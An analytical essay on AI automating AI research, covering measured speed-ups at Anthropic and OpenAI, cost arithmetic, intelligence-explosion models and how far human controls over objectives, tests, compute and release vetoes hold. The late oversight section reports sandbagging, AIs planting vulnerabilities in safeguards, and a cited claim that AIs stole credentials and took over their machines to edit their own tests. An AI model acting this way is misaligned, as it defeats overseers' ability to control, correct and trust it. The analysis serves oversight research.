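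Anthropic has tested agents on a whole research project. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0 percent, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100 percent, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers scored about 23 percent after about a week. A team of Claude agents scored 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, proposing and running all the experiments themselves. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic says the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size it sells. The agents therefore did very well at research where they could measure their progress with a score, but less well at finding something the company could use.

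A second experiment tested judgement. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took a wrong turn. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. In November 2025 the best model's suggestion was rated better 51 percent of the time, and by April 2026 this had risen to 64 percent.

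In those moments, the human choice was known to be poor. In 127 others, where the researcher had made a good move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If good and bad moves were equally common, always using the model's choice would improve the next step in about 42 percent of cases. The upward trend is more informative than either percentage because the test stayed the same while the models changed.

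*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with people on the same skill, without choosing moments when the people had gone wrong. It used eight open-ended AI research tasks in which a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, and the model under test only designed them and drew conclusions. The baseline for each task was the best attempt from a group of 24 recruited experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as this baseline, needing about 43 percent as much for the same result. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

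On problems of this size, a leading model now chooses experiments better than the experts did. This weakens the common view that machines do the labour of AI research and people judge which experiments are worth running. However, eight tasks are few, and choosing experiments within a task is easier than choosing which task deserves a year's work.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If agents do more of the research and choose experiments well, models should improve faster. The best outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks,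 training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the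 data about equally well.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Including unreleased models raises the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results from released models alone could reflect a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make that interpretation much less plausible.

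The factor of 2 is far smaller than most of the speed-ups people quote from inside the company.

| What got faster or larger at Anthropic | When | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| A small training program, after Claude rewrote it | April 2026 | about 52 |
| Employees' own work, by their votes in informal polls | October 2026 | about 12 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Researchers' output, by their own estimate | March 2026 | about 4 |
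| The rate at which models improve, by METR's estimate | October 2026 | about 2 |
| The rate at which the index rises, with all developers' models | October 2026 | 1.4 |

The speed-up gets smaller as the measurement widens from a single task to the company's overall progress. The training program is an extreme case. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, so Claude's 52-fold speed-up is impressive, but the program was slow to begin with, and Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speed-up of real training. The polls are also weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without AI, and because a researcher who prepares an experiment twelve times as fast may still wait just as long for the training run.

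It is harder to tell whether AI caused the faster progress. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

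If the pace of progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 percent of that increase, or about 0.8, then the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI assistance has therefore made progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be now. If the pace has risen only to 1.4, the lower estimate, the same 80 percent share means AI has made progress about 1.3 times as fast.

Commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offered an explanation for the faster improvement in Anthropic's models that does not involve AI speeding up research. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited coding agents with that acceleration, because they were not yet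 good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, and it could be the same one-time benefit from the same kind of training.

This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, and it explains why the estimate falls when other developers' models are included. It fits less well with what METR heard about how researchers now work, though reports of faster experiments don't establish that progress is faster. A new kind of training should change the slope once, while agents that keep getting better at research should keep making it steeper. Nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's progress since the change as roughly linear, but a year of noisy scores is too little to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve.

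Outsiders also can't examine much of what persuaded METR. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, METR said this leaves readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers also have to rely more on Anthropic's wording. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

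The distinction matters because twice the old pace is also the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's policy. Cotra thinks the company has already reached it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

### OpenAI's falling loss

The second outside measurement concerns pretraining at OpenAI. In November 2026 the company published the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 of its base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. A lower loss means that the model predicts the code better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithm is natural, perplexity was falling by about 2 percent a year and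 is now falling by about 14 percent a year.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, thinks that public information largely explains the break. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before a model known as Spud arrived in about March 2026. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ideas that people had developed at an ordinary pace, and used chips that were already available for a successful run. The loss would then fall steeply for a while even if agents had contributed nothing. A backlog also exaggerates the break by making progress look too slow before it and too fast after it.

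A lower loss doesn't necessarily make a model more useful either. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published his company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. He called loss an excellent research tool but noted that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. The calendar company could switch to a base model that predicts code much better and find that its agent fixes no more bugs, because nobody has yet trained the new model to complete a repair.

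Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note of 5 December on why OpenAI's loss breaks from its earlier trend while two capability indices, including the ECI, do not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Loss doesn't measure this ability, which partly determines a model's score on hard problems.

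OpenAI's record is therefore good evidence that its pretraining suddenly got much better in 2026, but weak evidence of how much AI contributed. METR's assessment of Anthropic is stronger evidence of AI's contribution there, because the evaluators could question the people doing the work and examine other possible causes. Together, they suggest that AI has probably sped up progress at Anthropic somewhat, most likely by less than a factor of 2, and that nobody outside OpenAI can yet quantify the effect there.

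### What one improvement costs

Live Science emphasized the hope that self-improving AI will make models cheaper to develop. Faster progress doesn't guarantee lower costs, because a company can speed up by spending more.

The cost of an improvement depends on the changes that fail as well as those that work. If proposing a change costs *p*, testing it costs *v*, and a fraction *q* of all changes are worth keeping, then each useful change costs

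(*p* + *v*) / *q*

The study of the "RSI tax" found that testing makes up by far the larger part of the cost, so the following invented example starts with testing at 80 percent of the total.

| Who proposes the changes | Cost to propose one | Cost to test one | Worth keeping | Cost per useful change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | $20 | $80 | 1 in 10 | $1,000 |
| An agent that is just as good and ten times cheaper | $2 | $80 | 1 in 10 | $820 |
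| An agent that is ten times cheaper but less selective | $2 | $80 | 1 in 20 | $1,640 |
| An agent that costs as much as the engineers but chooses better | $20 | $80 | 1 in 5 | $500 |

Cheap ideas cut the cost of each useful change by only 18 percent, and they raise it by 64 percent if they are half as likely to work. Agents make it easy to test too many weak ideas, because they can produce a hundred plausible changes as readily as one. Anthropic says its staff now have far more new ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. An agent that chooses well halves the cost of each useful change, even if its work costs as much as the engineers'. The skill measured in *TasteVal* may therefore matter more to the development budget than the ability to write code. If an AI's better choices cut the cost of testing by a factor of 2.3 and left everything else in the first row unchanged, each useful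 change would cost about $550.

Testing can also become cheaper, for example when a small model's behavior reliably predicts a large one's. It won't always do so. The methods that Claude's agents found for supervising a stronger model succeeded on the small problem, but that success did not carry over cleanly, and the company would have had to pay for large runs to find that out.

The same project allows a rough comparison of labour costs. The agents used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per hour of work. Two researchers who each cost their employer $500,000 a year would cost about $19,000 for a week. On that assumption, the agents cost nearly the same as the researchers but closed more than four times as much of the gap. The comparison leaves out the researchers' compute and the time people spent choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules. The problem also had an unusually clear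 score, so the result is close to the best case for agents.

In everyday use, agents have not made research cheap. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but the chips that serve its researchers can't serve customers or train models at the same time. This spending buys extra work and comes on top of the researchers' salaries. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published what a given gain in capability cost before and after its staff had agents.

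METR's findings are indirect evidence about cost. If Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, then each gain now requires less additional training compute. This suggests that the training compute for a given gain costs less, but the total cost may not have fallen, because it also includes the chips that run the agents and the people who check their work.

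Companies won't necessarily spend less if each gain costs less. In August 2026, OpenAI placed new security restrictions on its Astra model, and the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Chips for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI concluded that restricted compute will naturally find other uses. Compute saved by a better method is just as easy to reassign. If a laboratory can make each improvement for half the price, it will probably make twice as many, especially if its competitors are doing the same.

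AI is therefore more likely to get cheaper at a fixed level of ability than at the level of the next leading model. A small company that wants an AI to fix bugs as well as last year's best model could benefit a great deal. A frontier laboratory faces harder problems each year, and may need so many more attempts that they cancel the savings on each one.

### When a laboratory can't buy more chips

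Chinese laboratories have a stronger reason than saving money to get better results from the chips they have, because the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. An American company that needs more compute can usually buy it, though it may have to wait, while a Chinese company may be unable to buy the same chips legally at any price.

Suppose one laboratory has 100,000 chips and another has 10,000. If both learn to get the same gain from half the compute, the first still has ten times as much compute as the second. But the second can now train a model that would previously have required 20,000 chips, more than it could buy. For such a laboratory, a better method is worth more than the electricity and rent it saves.

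Changes to the harness are especially attractive because they don't require a new pretraining run. With a better harness, such as Weco's research agent, a cheap model can outscore a much more expensive one on some tasks. A laboratory short of chips can use such improvements immediately and apply them to all its models.

But self-improvement also uses chips. Suppose the smaller laboratory sets aside 3,000 of its 10,000 chips to run agents and test their proposals. It has 7,000 left for training, so the agents must make training about 43 percent more efficient for the laboratory to break even. The larger laboratory could set aside the same 3,000 and lose only 3 percent of its training capacity, so it would need an efficiency gain of about 3.1 percent.

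Evidence from Anthropic may be a poor guide to what Chinese laboratories can expect. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up from better research labour, with no sign that a lack of compute limited it, rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, though bottlenecks could still appear later. Anthropic achieved that speed-up with far more chips than most of its Chinese competitors can get. With fewer chips, experiments would start queuing for compute sooner. A laboratory with enough compute to test only five changes a day has little use for an agent that can propose a hundred, and mostly needs one that can pick the right five.

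## Whether a closed loop leads to an intelligence explosion

If AI took over all the research at a laboratory, each model would design the next. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. That conclusion needs four premises, and his argument supports only the first two:

1. AI can do all the work of AI research.
2. Better AI does this work faster.
3. Each improvement speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement.
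4. Nothing outside the loop sets the pace.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time, which hardly anyone expects to happen literally. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps getting faster without any more people or chips.

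### More researchers or better ones

The first premise can fail even if AI does nearly all the work, because the small part it doesn't do limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). If AI can improve only one of two necessary steps in training a model, progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until someone improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

*From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, suggests that the missing part could be the ability to form new concepts. Its example is a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science. Without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation, the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science, with a machine-checked proof.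 This shows that AI can find results that human experts missed for decades. But people had already defined that problem, so the refutation is only weak evidence that AI can invent the concepts a new field needs.

The argument may hold even if the first premise is only partly true. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which an intelligence explosion can happen while people still do some tasks, if AI takes over the rest of software and hardware research fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks AI will take over last.

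If AI can do the research, a laboratory could run a great many AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one benchmark, an agent used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models.

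But 20 million researchers are useful only if numbers can make up for talent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to many economic models because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This objection weakens the case for an explosion driven by more copies of the same AI. But it strengthens the case for one driven by smarter AI, because if no number of mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one, a model that becomes excellent adds something that more copies could not. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) similarly distinguishes an explosion in speed from one in intelligence.

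### A model with two numbers

Research usually gets harder as a field matures. Keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. *From AGI to ASI* argues that rising difficulty may slow progress only slightly, because a laboratory could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year of growth in computing power and efficiency. That conclusion is premature, because difficulty rises with progress rather than with time. If AI researchers made 50 years of progress in one year, they would also face 50 years' worth of added difficulty in that year.

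The third premise therefore depends on a comparison between two numbers. Suppose each doubling of AI capability increases the speed of research by a fraction *g* and the difficulty of the next doubling by a fraction *h*. The next doubling then takes

(1 + *h*) / (1 + *g*)

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, *g* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.2, this ratio is 0.8. The second doubling takes 9.6 months, the third 7.7, and so on. Even endlessly many doublings would take only 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so capability would become infinite after five years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff did a similar calculation in 1985 with a ratio of one half.

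If the two values are swapped, the ratio is 1.25 and progress slows. The tenth doubling takes more than seven years. AI does all the research in both cases, so we can't predict from full automation alone whether progress will explode.

The best available estimates slightly favour an explosion. Chan and colleagues use a study of three areas of AI research, and the averages across those areas correspond to a *g* of about 1.64 and an *h* of about 1.01. At those values, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last. If software now doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But in two of the three areas, *h* could plausibly be larger than *g*. The data also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have depended on more chips. On the other hand, the data mostly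 leave out improvements in post-training and harnesses, so the estimate of *g* could be too low.

These estimates describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that today, a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 percent since coding agents launched. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be getting stronger.

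### When every cycle takes at least three months

In the first calculation, the twentieth doubling takes about five days. A large training run can take three months or more, and developers then have to test the model. Suppose each doubling needs its own training and testing, which adds three months however fast the research goes.

| Case | 1st doubling | 5th | 10th | 20th | Time for 20 doublings |
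|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 0.5, *h* = 0.2 | 12 months | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 5 years |
| *g* = 0.2, *h* = 0.5 | 12 months | 29 | 89 | 833 | 343 years |
| *g* = 0.5, *h* = 0.2, plus 3 months per cycle | 15 months | 7.9 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 10 years |

With the extra three months, the explosion turns into steady, fast growth. After 60 months, when the first case would have reached infinity, capability has doubled only five times. The pace then levels off at one doubling every three months, or a 16-fold gain each year. Cunningham and colleagues would not call this an explosion, but Chan and colleagues might, because AI would advance as far in one year as it would have in five at the starting pace.

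Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves more generally that capability can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the length of a cycle shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every cycle takes three months, for example, only finitely many fit into any finite period, however large the gains are. Progress could still keep accelerating without capability ever becoming infinite, as it would if one cycle doubled capability, the next quadrupled it and the one after that multiplied it by 16. Ord considers growth of this kind the default once a mathematical model includes the length of the cycle.

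A minimum cycle time could also keep progress from reaching the forecast tenfold pace. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, the pace could rise only 1.5-fold, from one doubling every 4.5 months to one every 3 months. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving the same model repeatedly in post-training or by changing only its harness, as AIDE² did. Nobody knows how far such improvements can go before a laboratory needs a new base model.

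### An explosion that burns itself out

The worked example keeps *g* and *h* the same forever. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, lets the corresponding quantities change as AI advances. The central measure resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

*R* = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of research, *χ* is the fraction of that increase that gets through testing and integration into the next system, and *σ* is how quickly research gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles if *R* is above 1, and its effect fades if *R* is below 1.

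The fraction *χ* can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. In the first case above, research speeds up by 50 percent and gets 20 percent harder. If a backlog of unreviewed code reduced the speed-up to a third of that, research would be only about 17 percent faster, less than the 20 percent rise in difficulty, so progress would slow down. A laboratory could therefore raise *R* above 1 by fixing its review process, without a better model.

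More money and chips make research faster, but in this model they don't change *R* by themselves, because the laboratory also reaches the harder problems sooner. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence of an explosion, and *R* can rise above 1 before anyone notices a change in pace. The delay between cycles limits the speed here too. If *R* is 2 and an improvement takes six months to affect research, the benefit of a small head start can double at most every six months, however many researchers the laboratory adds.

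Burtsev runs the model with several strengths of feedback. Capability starts at 0 and can't exceed 1, the limit of the current approach to AI. Human-level AI (AGI) corresponds to 0.5 and superintelligence (ASI) to 0.8. The second column of this table follows from the formula and *χ*'s starting value of one half.

| Feedback (*a*) | *R* at the start | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
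|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

In the second row, *R* never reaches 1, yet feedback makes superintelligence arrive about 22 years earlier. In the last row, the step from AGI to superintelligence takes less than half a year. But *R* ends up below 1 in every scenario, because research gets harder near the limit. A new approach to AI could raise the limit and start another burst of progress.

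Burtsev presents these dates as illustrations, not forecasts, and no data yet determine *a*. The 24-year baseline comes from expert surveys, one of them from 2023, and looks slow now. The last two rows assume that AI development is already amplifying itself. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9 percent, against a threshold of 15 percent, corresponds to an *R* of about 0.6. That puts the present closest to the middle row, though the comparison is rough because the two papers measure capability differently.

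A single laboratory may also be the wrong unit for measuring *R*. Suppose two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from each other's papers and tools. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined *R* is 1.1.

### Compute, chips and experiments

*From AGI to ASI* assumes that human-level AI already exists and asks what could slow the path from there to superintelligence. It gives no threshold like Burtsev's. It concludes that recursive improvement could explode, taper off quickly or do anything in between, because there is no earlier case to estimate the curve from. Growth in a finite world eventually levels off, but no one knows at what point. Evaluation is one of the barriers the report considers most plausible, since improvement may stall if people can't produce reliable tests for superhuman systems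 fast enough.

Compute is also a problem for the fourth premise. AI researchers can think of ideas quickly, but they need chips to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs used the rest. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to work out how far extra research labour can replace compute for experiments. They describe the findings as inconclusive in their later paper with Cunningham.

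Whether a closed loop leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how large experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues explain that the limited data suggest better software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments reliably predict what will work at full size, a fixed supply of chips might be enough. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better AI may find ways to learn more from each experiment.

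AI could also help design and pay for more chips. A more capable model earns more revenue, which buys more compute for the next one, so compute is partly inside the loop. But this part of the loop is much slower because factories, power plants and data centres take years to build. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI. If the infrastructure available when AGI arrives can support only twice the compute AGI needs, the shortage delays superintelligence, but if it can support eight times the compute AGI needs, infrastructure stays ahead of the software's needs.

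Experiments outside computers are slower still, and AI can't make a chemical reaction finish sooner by thinking faster. These delays might do little to slow software research, but they would hold back new kinds of chips and most of the benefits people hope for in medicine. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, from a broad one that extends to other useful work. A laboratory could achieve the narrow kind without its models getting any better at treating patients.

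### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea of AI recursively improving itself. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. Many of the researchers therefore took the risk seriously without being confident that an explosion would happen.

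Compute came up as a limit in eleven interviews, and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. The interviews took place before the 2026 results on choosing experiments, which suggest this skill is improving quickly.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail repeatedly. Sceptics pointed out that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. One academic said that raising the subject at a university could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

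The interviews help explain why AI researchers disagree, but the counts are a poor guide to how common each view is in the field. Only about one in seven of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part. They found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal recommendations, which probably favoured people who already took the idea seriously.

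The split isn't only between companies and universities. Chan and 21 co-authors, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, agree that an explosion is possible and deserves urgent preparation, but not that it is certain. Philosophers also disagree. According to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), David Chalmers has defended an influential argument for an explosion, while critics such as Thorstad argue that its assumptions about growth lack support.

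### Level 5 without an explosion, and the reverse

The roadmap's Level 5 does not require this acceleration. Suppose the calendar agent rewrites its own method after every round of improvement. Each rewrite makes it 20 percent faster at finding and repairing faults, but the remaining faults are 50 percent harder. The agent is at Level 5, yet each round takes 1.25 times as long as the one before. HyperAgents, the system that best fits Level 5, showed no explosion either. Its improved versions had an early lead, but it faded.

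Progress can also accelerate sharply without Level 5. Suppose engineers decide which weaknesses to fix, how to fix them and what training data to use, and a Level 1 AI only carries out their plans. If each new model makes the whole process 50 percent faster while research gets 20 percent harder, each doubling takes 80 percent as long as the last. A large purchase of chips could also speed up progress, even without feedback from AI.

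The Level 1 acceleration would slow once the engineers' decisions took up most of the time. The company could then go faster by letting the AI make those decisions too. One professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would do everything they could to remove the humans.

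## What people still decide at Level 5, and whether it should be built

A company could leave people in charge of its research even if they no longer did any of it. According to The Rundown AI, the roadmap lets people at Level 5 set objectives, protect evaluations, grant access to resources and veto releases. It doesn't require them to. Level 5 depends only on whether the AI changes its own method of improvement, so a system would still be at Level 5 if its developers gave up all four of these powers.

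Some of the four powers would remain more effective than others against a system that works faster than its reviewers or understands the research better than they do.

### Objectives, tests, chips and vetoes

The system's speed matters little when people set an objective, because they only have to decide it once. A gap in their understanding matters more, because every objective leaves open how to meet it. Suppose the calendar company tells its agent to reduce the number of meetings shown at the wrong time. The agent could repair the time-zone code, or it could make every user confirm the time zone before saving a booking, which would also reduce errors but annoy users. Engineers would notice the extra step within a day. If they no longer understood a new way of training models, they might never notice a similar shortcut in it.

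In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the game theorist and AI researcher Vincent Conitzer imagines a much wider gap. He compares people to a dog whose owner is choosing between moving to Japan and moving to Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or the park first, but it can't give useful feedback on the move. People might likewise be able to tell a very advanced AI what they want from daily life but be unable to judge its larger plans.

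Speed also weakens protected evaluations, because reserved tests become less reliable with use. A test that can support 200 decisions will last nearly 17 years at one decision a month, but only 20 days at ten a day. A system that understands a test can also defeat it without tampering with it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists two abilities of this kind that the company is studying. One is "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use. The other is undermining safeguards, for example by planting vulnerabilities in their code, which is a particular problem at a laboratory where AI writes most of the code.

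Outside evaluators can help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This is good protection against a company judging itself too leniently, but it helps less if a system is too fast or too clever for human evaluators.

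Human control over resources would probably last longest. People can cut off a research programme's chips without understanding the research, and a spending limit set in advance works at machine speed. But a system can become more capable without using more chips. If a system limited to 10,000 chips halves the compute it needs three times, it can do what once took 80,000. The limit also fails if the system can get around it. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, points out that AIs have already stolen credentials and taken control of the computers they run on to edit their own tests. A July essay on Huxiu adds that an AI might trick people into giving up their control of critical resources.

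To use a veto on releases well, people need time to review each version and the ability to understand it. Suppose a thorough review takes two weeks. Reviewers can examine every version if a new one arrives every four weeks, but only one in seven if one arrives every two days. The company then has to make the system wait, let most versions through unexamined, or rely on summaries written by another AI. Waiting lets people keep their veto, but a competitor that skips the reviews can produce seven times as many versions.

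Even reviewers with plenty of time may approve everything. Conitzer asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever overrule an opaque program that labels the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to fairly simple programs in familiar work, researchers will find it much harder to reject a superhuman AI's argument that its more capable successor is safe.

The veto can also come too late. An agent that works only inside a laboratory can shape later models before anyone proposes to release it. If the calendar company refuses to release version 12 after version 12 has written the training data for version 13, it has kept a flawed product from customers but not from its own research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, would move the check earlier by requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement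 learning run. OpenAI says it aspires to make this documentation a full "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the sort that aviation and nuclear power use.

### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a policy that calls for extra precautions once AI automates enough of their research. This table covers OpenAI's framework (version 2, 15 April 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (the version effective 8 July 2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1). It relies on The Rundown AI's descriptions of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies.

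| Policy | Threshold for automated AI research | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
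| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or sharply accelerates development | Security research and comprehensive logs of internal AI development |
| Google DeepMind | AI could fully automate a team that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost | Attention to the risks of internal use as well as release |

These thresholds mostly measure how much work AI can do, how fast and at what cost, while the roadmap's levels are defined by which decisions AI makes. A system can therefore meet a threshold without reaching a given level, or reach the level without meeting the threshold.

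OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of a fifth of the time a generation took in 2024, which implies that a generation then took about 20 weeks. Suppose engineers' decisions took three of those weeks, and coding, experiments and training took the other 17. If a Level 1 AI cut the 17 weeks to one, each generation would take four weeks, and OpenAI would reach its Critical threshold after keeping up that pace for several months. If the engineers' decisions took five weeks instead, no Level 1 AI could bring OpenAI to the threshold unless the engineers also decided faster.

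Something similar may already have happened at Anthropic. Claude does not yet work fully autonomously there, but Cotra thinks research has reached the pace that the company's policy defines as dramatic acceleration.

It is easier for a system to fit Level 5 without crossing any of the thresholds. HyperAgents did this by changing its own method of improvement without speeding up any company's research. Cost can also keep a system below a threshold. An AI that replaced every researcher but cost ten times their salaries would not meet Google DeepMind's condition or the first part of Anthropic's, but it could still meet OpenAI's, which does not mention cost.

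A laboratory needs to know a system's level to help it decide which changes to inspect, and the threshold to help it judge how little time it may have to inspect them.

But the thresholds are hard to enforce. Anthropic acknowledges that its threshold has been difficult to apply, and the wide uncertainty in METR's estimate of the company's acceleration shows why. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

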